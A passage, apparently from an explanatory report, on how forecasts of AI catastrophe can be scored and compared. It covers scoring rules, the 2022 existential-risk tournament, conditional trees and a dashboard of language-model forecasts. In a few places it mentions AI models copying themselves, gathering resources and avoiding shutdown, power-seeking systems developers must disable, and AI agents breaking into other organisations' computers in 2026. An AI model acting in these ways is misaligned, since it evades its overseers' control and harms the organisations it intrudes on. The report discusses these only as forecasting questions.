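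The result applies to the exponent α from section 6, which sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. Two forecasters could use very different values of α and still have almost the same expected score. This makes it harder to learn the chance of an AI catastrophe by scoring forecasts of ordinary AI accidents.

Yes-or-no questions about catastrophe can still be scored. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to the true probability that more than 10% of humanity will die by 2050. The problem is that there are too few such questions. Brehmer and Strokorb also note that people often need something less extreme than the tail itself, such as the loss that only one year in 100 exceeds, and scoring rules can handle that better.

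*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that using several scoring rules together doesn't help. It proposes checking calibration directly among the extreme cases. The first check is whether outcomes pass a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and the second is whether the outcomes that pass it are as large as the forecasts imply. A forecaster can pass one check and fail the other. Allen and colleagues tried the method on European rainfall, where there are many heavy storms to count. It might work for losses from cybercrime, but neither check can be applied to AI catastrophes because none have happened.

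### Predicting other forecasters

Another approach is to replace the missing outcome with something available now, such as other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad, Tetlock and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

An organiser could put the same question to two groups of skilled forecasters who don't communicate, then pay each person that week according to how close they come to the other group's median. If one group's median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 4%, somebody in the other group who said 5% earns more than somebody who said 20%.

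The hope is that people will answer honestly because accuracy is the obvious thing to aim for. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes this as a *Schelling point*, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. If everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural one to give.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that resolved, so that they could check the answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on the real outcome. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is encouraging because the forecasters under reciprocal scoring did not expect a reward for predicting the real outcome.

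It is less clear that the method would work for forecasts about 2100. On a question that will soon resolve, forecasters can look at recent data and expect others to do the same. On AI catastrophe, the easiest number to agree on may be one that is already well known. If forecasters trying to guess another panel's median all wrote down LEAP's 5%, they could earn a good reward without thinking about AI.

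The method also discourages people from using what only they know. An engineer might think the risk is 2%, then raise her estimate to 20% after seeing an alarming unpublished test. The other group hasn't seen the test, so the answer that would score best is still 2%. This is a serious weakness in forecasting AI risk, because some of the most important evidence is inside a few companies.

Reciprocal scoring solves one problem with conditional forecasts, because an organiser can immediately compare the answers for both of LEAP's scenarios with another group's answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) proposes extending the idea beyond probabilities. Forecasters could also predict how others will judge the insight of an explanation, the usefulness of a question or the likely effect of a policy to reduce the risk.

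### The Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to hide unusual opinions. In 2004 the MIT researcher Dražen Prelec published a method meant to avoid this, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

Let x̄ₖ be the share of people who choose answer k, and let ȳₖ be the geometric mean of everybody's predictions of that share. A respondent who chooses answer k and predicts shares yⱼ for all the possible answers j scores

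ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + c Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ).

The first term is positive when the respondent's answer is surprisingly common. The second is a penalty for predicting the shares badly, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The number c, which must be above zero, sets how much the predictions count.

For example, 100 researchers answer the question "Is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at least 5%?" Forty say yes, and they predict that 40% of the group will say yes. The other 60 say no, and they predict that only 20% will say yes. With c set to 1, the scores are:

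| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score for answer | Score for prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 26% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| No | 60% | 71% | −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.28 |

The minority scores higher because its view was more common than the group expected.

The scoring rewards honest answers because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone worried about AI will usually expect worry to be more common than an unworried person does. She therefore expects the group to underestimate how many people share her view, so her true answer is the one most likely to be surprisingly common.

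Prelec's proof requires a large group whose members would all draw the same conclusions from the same evidence and who expect each other to answer honestly. The requirement that they draw the same conclusions probably fails for AI catastrophe, since people who have read the same arguments for years still disagree about them.

Even when it works, the serum only shows what people believe. Prelec and two colleagues later suggested that the surprisingly common answer is also more likely to be correct. For example, many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also tend to know about this mistake, so they predict that "Philadelphia" will be a popular answer, and "Harrisburg" turns out to be more common than the group expected. With AI catastrophe, both the worried and the sceptical think they understand the other side's mistake, so it is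 hard to say which side is like the people who know about Harrisburg.

### Agreement and accuracy

In its 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted the other participants' forecasts well. Those who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI.

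If people who are good at predicting other people are also good at predicting events, this is a reason to lower the estimates. But there is a more mundane explanation, which is that people often assume others think as they do. Most of the tournament's participants gave extinction a chance of only a few per cent, so anyone who shared that view could predict the others well by consulting their own opinion. Someone who put the chance at 50% would have had to imagine views very different from their own.

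Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some may have been more pessimistic in general, whatever they knew about each danger. The institute presented its measure as a possible early sign of long-range accuracy that it was still testing, and the result doesn't support a much stronger claim.

No method based on agreement can detect an error that everyone shares. Suppose each of 100 forecasters is wrong by about 10 percentage points for personal reasons, and all of them are also 5 points too low because they rely on the same mistaken assumption. Averaging reduces the personal errors to about 1 point but leaves the shared error at 5. A second group that made the same assumption would also be about 5 points too low, so the two groups would nearly agree despite the error.

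The scientists who underestimated the yield of the 1954 bomb test at Bikini Atoll shared a mistake of this kind. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded any of them for predicting 6 megatons and penalised a colleague who had worked out the right answer. People who forecast AI risk read many of the same essays and know many of the same people, so they could easily share mistakes that make their forecasts too high or too low.

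### Coherence checks

Readers can find some mistakes without knowing the outcome or consulting a second group of forecasters, because the probabilities contradict each other. If everyone dying counts as a catastrophe, extinction can't be more likely than catastrophe. The chance of an event by 2050 can't be higher than its chance by 2100, and AI-caused extinction can't be more likely than extinction from all causes.

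Breaking one of these rules makes a forecast worse in a way that can be proved beforehand. Take a forecaster who gives extinction a 3% chance and catastrophe a 2% chance. Changing both to 2.5% improves the sum of her two Brier scores whatever happens:

| What happens | 3% extinction, 2% catastrophe | 2.5% for both |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.00130 | 0.00125 |
| Catastrophe without extinction | 0.96130 | 0.95125 |
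| Extinction | 1.90130 | 1.90125 |

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that for any set of forecasts that contradict one another, there is a consistent set with a better total Brier score whatever happens. Forecasts can therefore be scored for consistency before their events happen.

If AI systems caused humanity to die out slowly because people stopped having children, that would count as extinction but not as an AI catastrophe, which has a five-year limit. A forecaster who took this possibility seriously could give extinction a higher probability than AI catastrophe without contradicting herself.

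Conditional forecasts can also be checked for consistency. An event's overall probability is a weighted average of its probabilities under the different scenarios, so it should lie between them. The LEAP experts' forecasts pass this check, since their overall medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 all fall between their medians for slow and rapid progress.

These checks work better on individuals' forecasts than on a group's medians, because medians can contradict one another even when every member is consistent. In AI Impacts' survey, the median forecast was higher for the narrower of two causes of extinction, but different people answered the two questions, so no respondent was necessarily inconsistent.

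Coherence is also easy to achieve. Someone who gives extinction a 0.001% chance and catastrophe a 0.01% chance is coherent, and so is someone who gives them 90% and 95%. Checking for coherence can expose careless forecasters, but it can't show which of two careful forecasters who disagree is more accurate.

### When the panel decides the answer

Some questions have no natural measurement to settle them, so the organisers let a panel decide the answer later. LEAP did this in its first survey when it asked how far AI would have advanced by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) reproduces the question: "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for the general level of AI progress?

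The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's first report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question had asked for a share of votes. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal explained that the two are different. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate has a 90% chance of winning.

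The share that a forecaster should expect is

s = pa + (1 − p)b,

where p is the chance of rapid progress, a is the share of panellists who will choose "rapid" if it happens and b is the share who will choose it if it doesn't. An answer of 23% could therefore come from people with very different beliefs:

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Chance of rapid progress |
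|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 95% | 15% | 10% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 90% | 23% | 0% |

The first report's reading is right only for certain values of a and b, for example when every panellist recognises rapid progress and nobody mistakes anything else for it. LEAP didn't ask for a and b, so nobody can work out the forecasters' probabilities from their answers.

A reader had raised the problem with the institute before passing it to titotal, and had also pointed out that the report left out the words "best matching". Panellists have to choose the closest of three descriptions, so they could choose "rapid" even if the world fell well short of that description. The institute accepted both points and corrected the report in November 2025. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

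LEAP's later question about AGI avoids this confusion because experts were asked for the probability that most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert's answer of 80% before 2100 is therefore a real probability, but it is a forecast of the panel's agreement. Few of today's panellists will still be voting in the 2090s, and their replacements may define AGI differently.

Panellists who forecast rapid progress may be inclined to see it when they vote, since that would make them look right. The organisers could reduce this bias by having a separate group vote. On a question about AI takeover, that group would also have to be free of AI influence.

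## Do short-run questions show who is right about the long run?

People who disagree about AI catastrophe also make forecasts that resolve within a few years. Doing better on those might be a reason to trust one side's forecast for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament allows this comparison. A few months before it began, Tetlock and two colleagues had warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

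### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's posts differ on the size of each group. One co-written by Bridget Williams lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while another, credited to the institute, has those numbers reversed.

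The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in teams that mixed the two. In the last stage, each team looked at another team's arguments. Teams also wrote up the strongest case for their median forecast, the case for higher and lower forecasts, and the points on which members still disagreed.

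Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so most of the money rewarded other things. According to Astral Codex Ten, participants could earn money by forecasting smaller events that might lead to a disaster, such as a limited nuclear exchange, in addition to the bonuses described in section 7.

The median forecasts for AI by 2100 were far apart:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
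|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 12% | About 2% | About 6 |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% | About 8 |

The two groups mostly agreed on questions with a long historical record, such as global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. Measured in percentage points, their disagreement about risk was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war.

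The Forecasting Research Institute says that few participants changed their minds over months of paid argument, even among the most active. It contacted some participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most still didn't want to change their forecasts. In contrast, forecasters on Metaculus raised their estimate of AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and summer 2023.

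### Why few people changed their minds

Some participants thought the format was partly to blame. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, said the tournament spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many of the superforecasters he dealt with thought recent progress in AI was hype, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the details.

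The experts who stayed to the end may also have been unusual. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months debating extinction with strangers are probably more open to strange ideas than most of their colleagues. That openness could also make them take the risk of extinction more seriously.

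Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer another explanation, which is confirmation bias. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The paper argues that this is what one would expect if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result is likely to embarrass them soon.

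The first part of this evidence is weak. Somebody who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people has no reason to expect anything extreme by 2024. Sceptics who give a very low forecast for 2100 face equally little risk of being shown wrong. The second part is better evidence of bias. Worried participants tended to guess too high when predicting others' forecasts, which also gives a simple reason why the people who predicted those forecasts best gave lower risks themselves.

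### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. (McCluskey's 59 is lower, presumably because many questions had several deadlines and he counted each only once.) The institute published the results that September and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

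Both groups underestimated AI. The next table shows the probability each had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
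| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On these four questions, the experts' probabilities were 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the other group's. Suppose you began with equal trust in the two groups and treated each as a single forecaster. If the four results were independent, you would multiply the ratios and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the results share an obvious cause, since AI improved faster than people expected. If they are one surprise measured four times, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

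The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but not overall. Their forecasts on green technology were further off than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, a sixtieth of what the experts expected and about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters expected. The AI forecasts came from different experts, so these mistakes don't count against the AI experts personally. But the mistakes show that specialists can expect too much of the technology they study. In 2022, the AI experts' higher forecasts could have looked like the same mistake.

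Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always expects things to carry on as before will score well over three quiet years, and will also predict no catastrophe by 2100. That score is no evidence for the prediction, because anyone following the rule would predict the same thing however great the danger was.

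### From capabilities to catastrophe

Participants' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their views about risk, which is the most important result for the long-run debate. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's median estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

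This rules out a strong connection better than a moderate one. With the reported dropout rates, about 110 people finished the tournament. If the analysis covered roughly that many, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.19 to count as significant. Luck also hides real relationships. The correlation we would expect to observe is

true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that comes from skill).

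If a quarter of the variation in people's scores on the 38 questions came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would show up as 0.15, too small to detect. A true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.3, which the institute would probably have noticed.

A reader of the original announcement said that a few people and groups with strong records in another forecasting contest gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed them because he shared their views.

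Even a perfect record of forecasting AI capabilities would answer only part of the question. A forecast of catastrophe combines the chance that people build very powerful AI with the chance that such AI leads to disaster, and an AI winning a mathematics medal is evidence mainly about the first. After the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. That is still a third of the experts' 3%, which did not assume AGI by 2070 and would presumably have been higher if it had.

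McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. If so, the other half would remain even if the superforecasters accepted that they had been wrong about AI progress. This fits the LEAP results in section 2, where the median expert's estimate was still far from Hubinger's when experts assumed rapid progress.

### Looking for a crux

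The institute's 22-person project, mentioned in section 3, was a smaller and more intensive debate in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, partly by video call. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

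By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small change had little to do with the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun getting attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4.

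The researchers tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two sides hadn't tried hard enough or didn't understand each other. The researchers found moderate evidence against this. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the worried group's position left out the first point in that group's own account, which was that survival requires many things to go right. Soares made this important argument against Carlsmith.

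The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, events up to 2030 should bring their forecasts closer together. The participants therefore proposed short-run questions and estimated how each possible answer would change their forecasts for 2100.

One of the best short-run questions was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would shift their views. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage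 points to about 21.5.

That sounds like a failure, but no question could have closed most of the gap unless the two sides disagreed about its likely answer. Take a worried forecaster at 25% and a sceptic at 1%, who both give some event a 20% chance. If it happens, they will move to 40% and 3%. If it doesn't, they will move to 21.25% and 0.5%. The gap of 24 points will become either 37 or 20.75, and the average of those, weighted by their chances, is

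0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 20.75 = 24.

Each person's current long-run forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they might hold after learning the answer to a short-run question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Otherwise, they should change their forecast already. So if two people give the short-run event the same chance, the expected gap between their long-run forecasts can never shrink, although a particular answer could shrink it a lot. The answer can matter greatly to both people even when the expected change in the gap is small.

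The two groups also mostly wanted to know different things. The worried group's best questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. People discuss near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability far more, but these did not seem to be strong cruxes for either group.

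Each group also found it informative to ask whether its own peers would change their minds. This could be sensible, because when people you trust change their minds, they may have seen new evidence. It is less useful as a warning sign if each person is waiting for the others to change first.

### A thousand years and two starting points

The researchers found more support for their third explanation, that the groups expected different things in the long run. The medians were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, when the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider range of harms, including a fall in human wellbeing to below 4 out of 10 (section 3).

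Some of that agreement comes from counting outcomes that almost everyone would survive, and the rest comes from ignoring when the outcomes would happen. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the 1,000 years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, and only part of that would be existential catastrophe. The worried group put most of its probability in this century.

The two groups didn't disagree much about whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. If an existential catastrophe requires AI of that kind, the groups' final forecasts imply that, if such AI is developed, the chance of it causing one is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group.

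The two groups disagreed about the long run. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for these systems to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

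The fourth explanation was that the two groups' outlooks differed on more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents. Both are reference classes from section 5, and no event before 2030 is likely to settle which one AI belongs to.

The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader thought they had little choice, because people who expect a break with history can't use history to prove it. Another agreed but didn't think this excused them. He said long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and if one fails to persuade a group with good forecasting records, its supporters should take that as a strong warning. He also thought the worried side had more to lose by changing its mind, since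 its members may see themselves as among the most important people in history. His warning would carry more weight if those records included questions like this one. The first 38 answers suggest that both sides include good short-run forecasters.

### How conditional trees work

The institute developed a more systematic way to find useful short-run questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named events that would change that estimate a lot, usually at three successive dates, and said what their new estimate would be after each event. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, either outright or given that an earlier event in the tree had happened.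 Interviewees could win $1,000 if their ideas produced one of the most valuable questions.

Most of the suggestions were too vague to resolve, so the researchers rewrote them with exact criteria. One of the 75 resulting questions asks whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will seriously restrict people's lives through administrative decisions. It resolves as "yes" if, for example, AI systems stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months.

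Eight superforecasters who had taken part in the adversarial collaboration spent about a minute answering each of the 75 questions. Their answers helped the researchers shorten the list, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions. Eleven worried experts answered some of the same questions.

The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their view. It is high only if the answer would change their view and they aren't already almost sure what it will be. The researchers also calculated each question's value as a share of the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

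The standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability p is its *entropy*,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. If U is the disaster and C is the indicator event, the value of learning whether C happens is

H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))].

The first term is the forecaster's current uncertainty, and the brackets contain the uncertainty the forecaster expects to have afterwards. An oracle would leave no uncertainty, so the maximum is H(P(U)).

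Rosenberg and colleagues give example figures for a worried participant and a sceptic, each with a different indicator that has a 20% chance of happening. Entropy gives the following values:

| | Worried participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance if the indicator happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Chance if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Uncertainty now | 0.562 | 0.0560 |
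| Expected uncertainty afterwards | 0.533 | 0.0508 |
| Share of uncertainty resolved | 5.2% | 9.3% |

This agrees with the researchers' statement that such questions are 5–10% as informative as an oracle. The worried participant's indicator is good news, perhaps a success in alignment, and would lower their estimate by almost 19 percentage points. The sceptic's indicator is bad news and would raise their estimate by only 2.4 points. But it resolves a larger share of the sceptic's uncertainty, because going from 1% to more than 3% is a big change for someone who thinks the disaster is very unlikely.

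### Which questions are informative

McCaslin and colleagues compared the new questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. These are some of the superforecasters' average ratings:

| Question | Source | Share of uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems seriously restrict people's lives by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
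| Will developers have to try to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Will researchers succeed in aligning superintelligence? | Platform | 0.28% |
| Will AI match human intelligence? | Platform | 0.14% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Eight people is a very small sample. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the same eight had helped to choose the interview questions and the popular questions weren't written for this purpose. Still, only a large bias would produce a ninefold difference.

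The ratings help explain why the tournament's results on AI progress did so little to settle the argument about risk. If superforecasters think they would learn almost nothing about the risk of extinction even from AI matching human intelligence, they are unlikely to change their minds because an AI wins a gold medal in mathematics.

However, they may have underestimated how fast AI would improve and therefore rated capability questions too low. A forecaster who thinks a milestone is unlikely will expect to learn less from a question about it. Suppose she puts the risk at 1% and says the milestone would raise it to 3%. If she gives the milestone a 2% chance, the question resolves about 0.5% of her uncertainty. If she gives it a 30% chance, the question resolves about 14%.

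### After the break-ins of 2026

Most of the collaboration's questions resolve in 2030, and a few of the indicators from the interviews run to 2050 or 2070. They can resolve "yes" before those dates, though, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are relevant to several of them.

The closest match is the question about power-seeking AI. It lists behaviour such as hacking and infiltrating key systems, and AI agents did break into other organisations' computers. But the question also requires developers to try to disable or destroy the AI, with a cost threshold of more than $5 million. Stopping a test or cutting off an agent's access might not count as disabling an AI, since the company keeps the model and can run it again. On a strict reading, the question would probably remain open.

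The break-ins also don't settle the crux about METR's tests. They show that agents can get into systems without permission, which could help a model copy itself or gather resources, but a "yes" requires evidence that a model can do both and also avoid shutdown. The sceptics said that demonstrations would change their views, so they should be somewhat more worried now than in 2023, even without a formal "yes". A "no" would reassure the worried group, but it can't come before the deadline at the end of 2029.

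The other leading indicators look further from being met. The break-ins caused no large-scale deaths, and they have little to do with AI systems keeping people from voting or using the internet.

The tournament's next batch of questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the odds will shift towards the experts by a factor of 9; otherwise, they will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91). The result will mainly test their views about the speed of AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much being right about 2030 should count in judging forecasts for 2100.

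McCaslin and colleagues also propose testing that year whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. All the values in this section's last two tables depend on people predicting their own reactions. A sceptic who said in 2023 that an event would triple her estimate may find it less impressive when it happens than she had imagined.

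## Can language models do the forecasting?

LEAP's experts last gave forecasts about AI catastrophe in May and June 2026, before that summer's break-ins by AI agents became public. Language models can answer the same questions every week. On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of language models' forecasts.

### How AIRO works

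The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score, with only one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities.

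The models forecast disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, according to Harford, to the death of 10% of humanity. For the smaller disasters, financial damage alone can be enough. For example, one forecast would come true with either 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. A separate question covers disempowerment.

The medians for 10 September 2026 were:

| By | AI catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause | Yearly chance of AI catastrophe since the previous date |
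|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 0.29% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 0.14% |

The models' median for 2050 is three times the LEAP experts' 2%. LEAP's medians imply nearly the same risk every year, while the models' medians imply that the risk peaks between 2031 and 2050. A peak would make sense if the main danger comes when AI first overtakes people and then fades if humanity survives.

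Opus 5 gave 1.5% for 2050 and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models must both have answered between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models therefore gave fairly similar forecasts, and Opus 5 gave a much lower one.

With only four models, the median depends heavily on which ones are included, and it can change without any new information about the world. If a new model with a forecast of 10% replaced Opus 5, the median for 2050 would rise to about 7%. If one with a forecast of 1% replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall below 4%.

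When Harford quoted the dashboard in the Financial Times on 23 September, the figure for AI catastrophe by 2050 was below 5%, while the figure for any cause was still 8.5%. The drop over those two weeks may reflect new evidence, or just random variation in the models' answers. In November, Kauk asked 241 models a different question about AI risk, five times each on the same day. Differences between repeated runs accounted for about 46% of the variation in single answers, so small weekly changes on a dashboard like AIRO may mean very little.

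### If AI improves faster

AIRO also links risk to AI progress. At launch, the models' median forecast for the best ECI score on 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 assuming a higher score, one that it gave AI a 25% chance of beating. The higher score raised the forecasts by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

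Language models may be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant gap about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts.

Even a good conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what. Alexander gives the example of voters electing Democrats because the economy is already bad. A Democratic win would then predict a bad economy without causing it. Similarly, a high ECI score might be a sign that companies are racing each other, and the racing could be what makes a catastrophe more likely. The institute is studying how well models distinguish causes from correlations by using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved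 game, change one thing and see what happens.

### Matching the superforecasters

The institute takes the models seriously mainly because of their record on ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions, half from data series such as share prices and economic statistics and half from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The superforecasters answered only one round, in July 2024, so the institute compares them with newer AI systems by adjusting the scores for question difficulty.

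In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the platform questions.

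The finding that Cassi's system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters doesn't show that the two were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41, so a gap like the one observed would not be unusual if they were, but a modest difference in skill could also produce it. The institute says that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

AIRO uses four general-purpose models rather than Cassi's system. Alexander estimates that such models are about six months behind specialised forecasters. AIRO's search tools may close some of that gap.

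The practical case for using models is stronger. Kauk's 3,330 queries cost about $35, or roughly a cent each, whereas Alexander says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Researchers can therefore ask a model hundreds of related questions and look for contradictions in its answers. The public can do something similar with Autocast, a Metaculus tool. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania and Metaculus's director of product tried it on the question of whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

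### Copying the crowd

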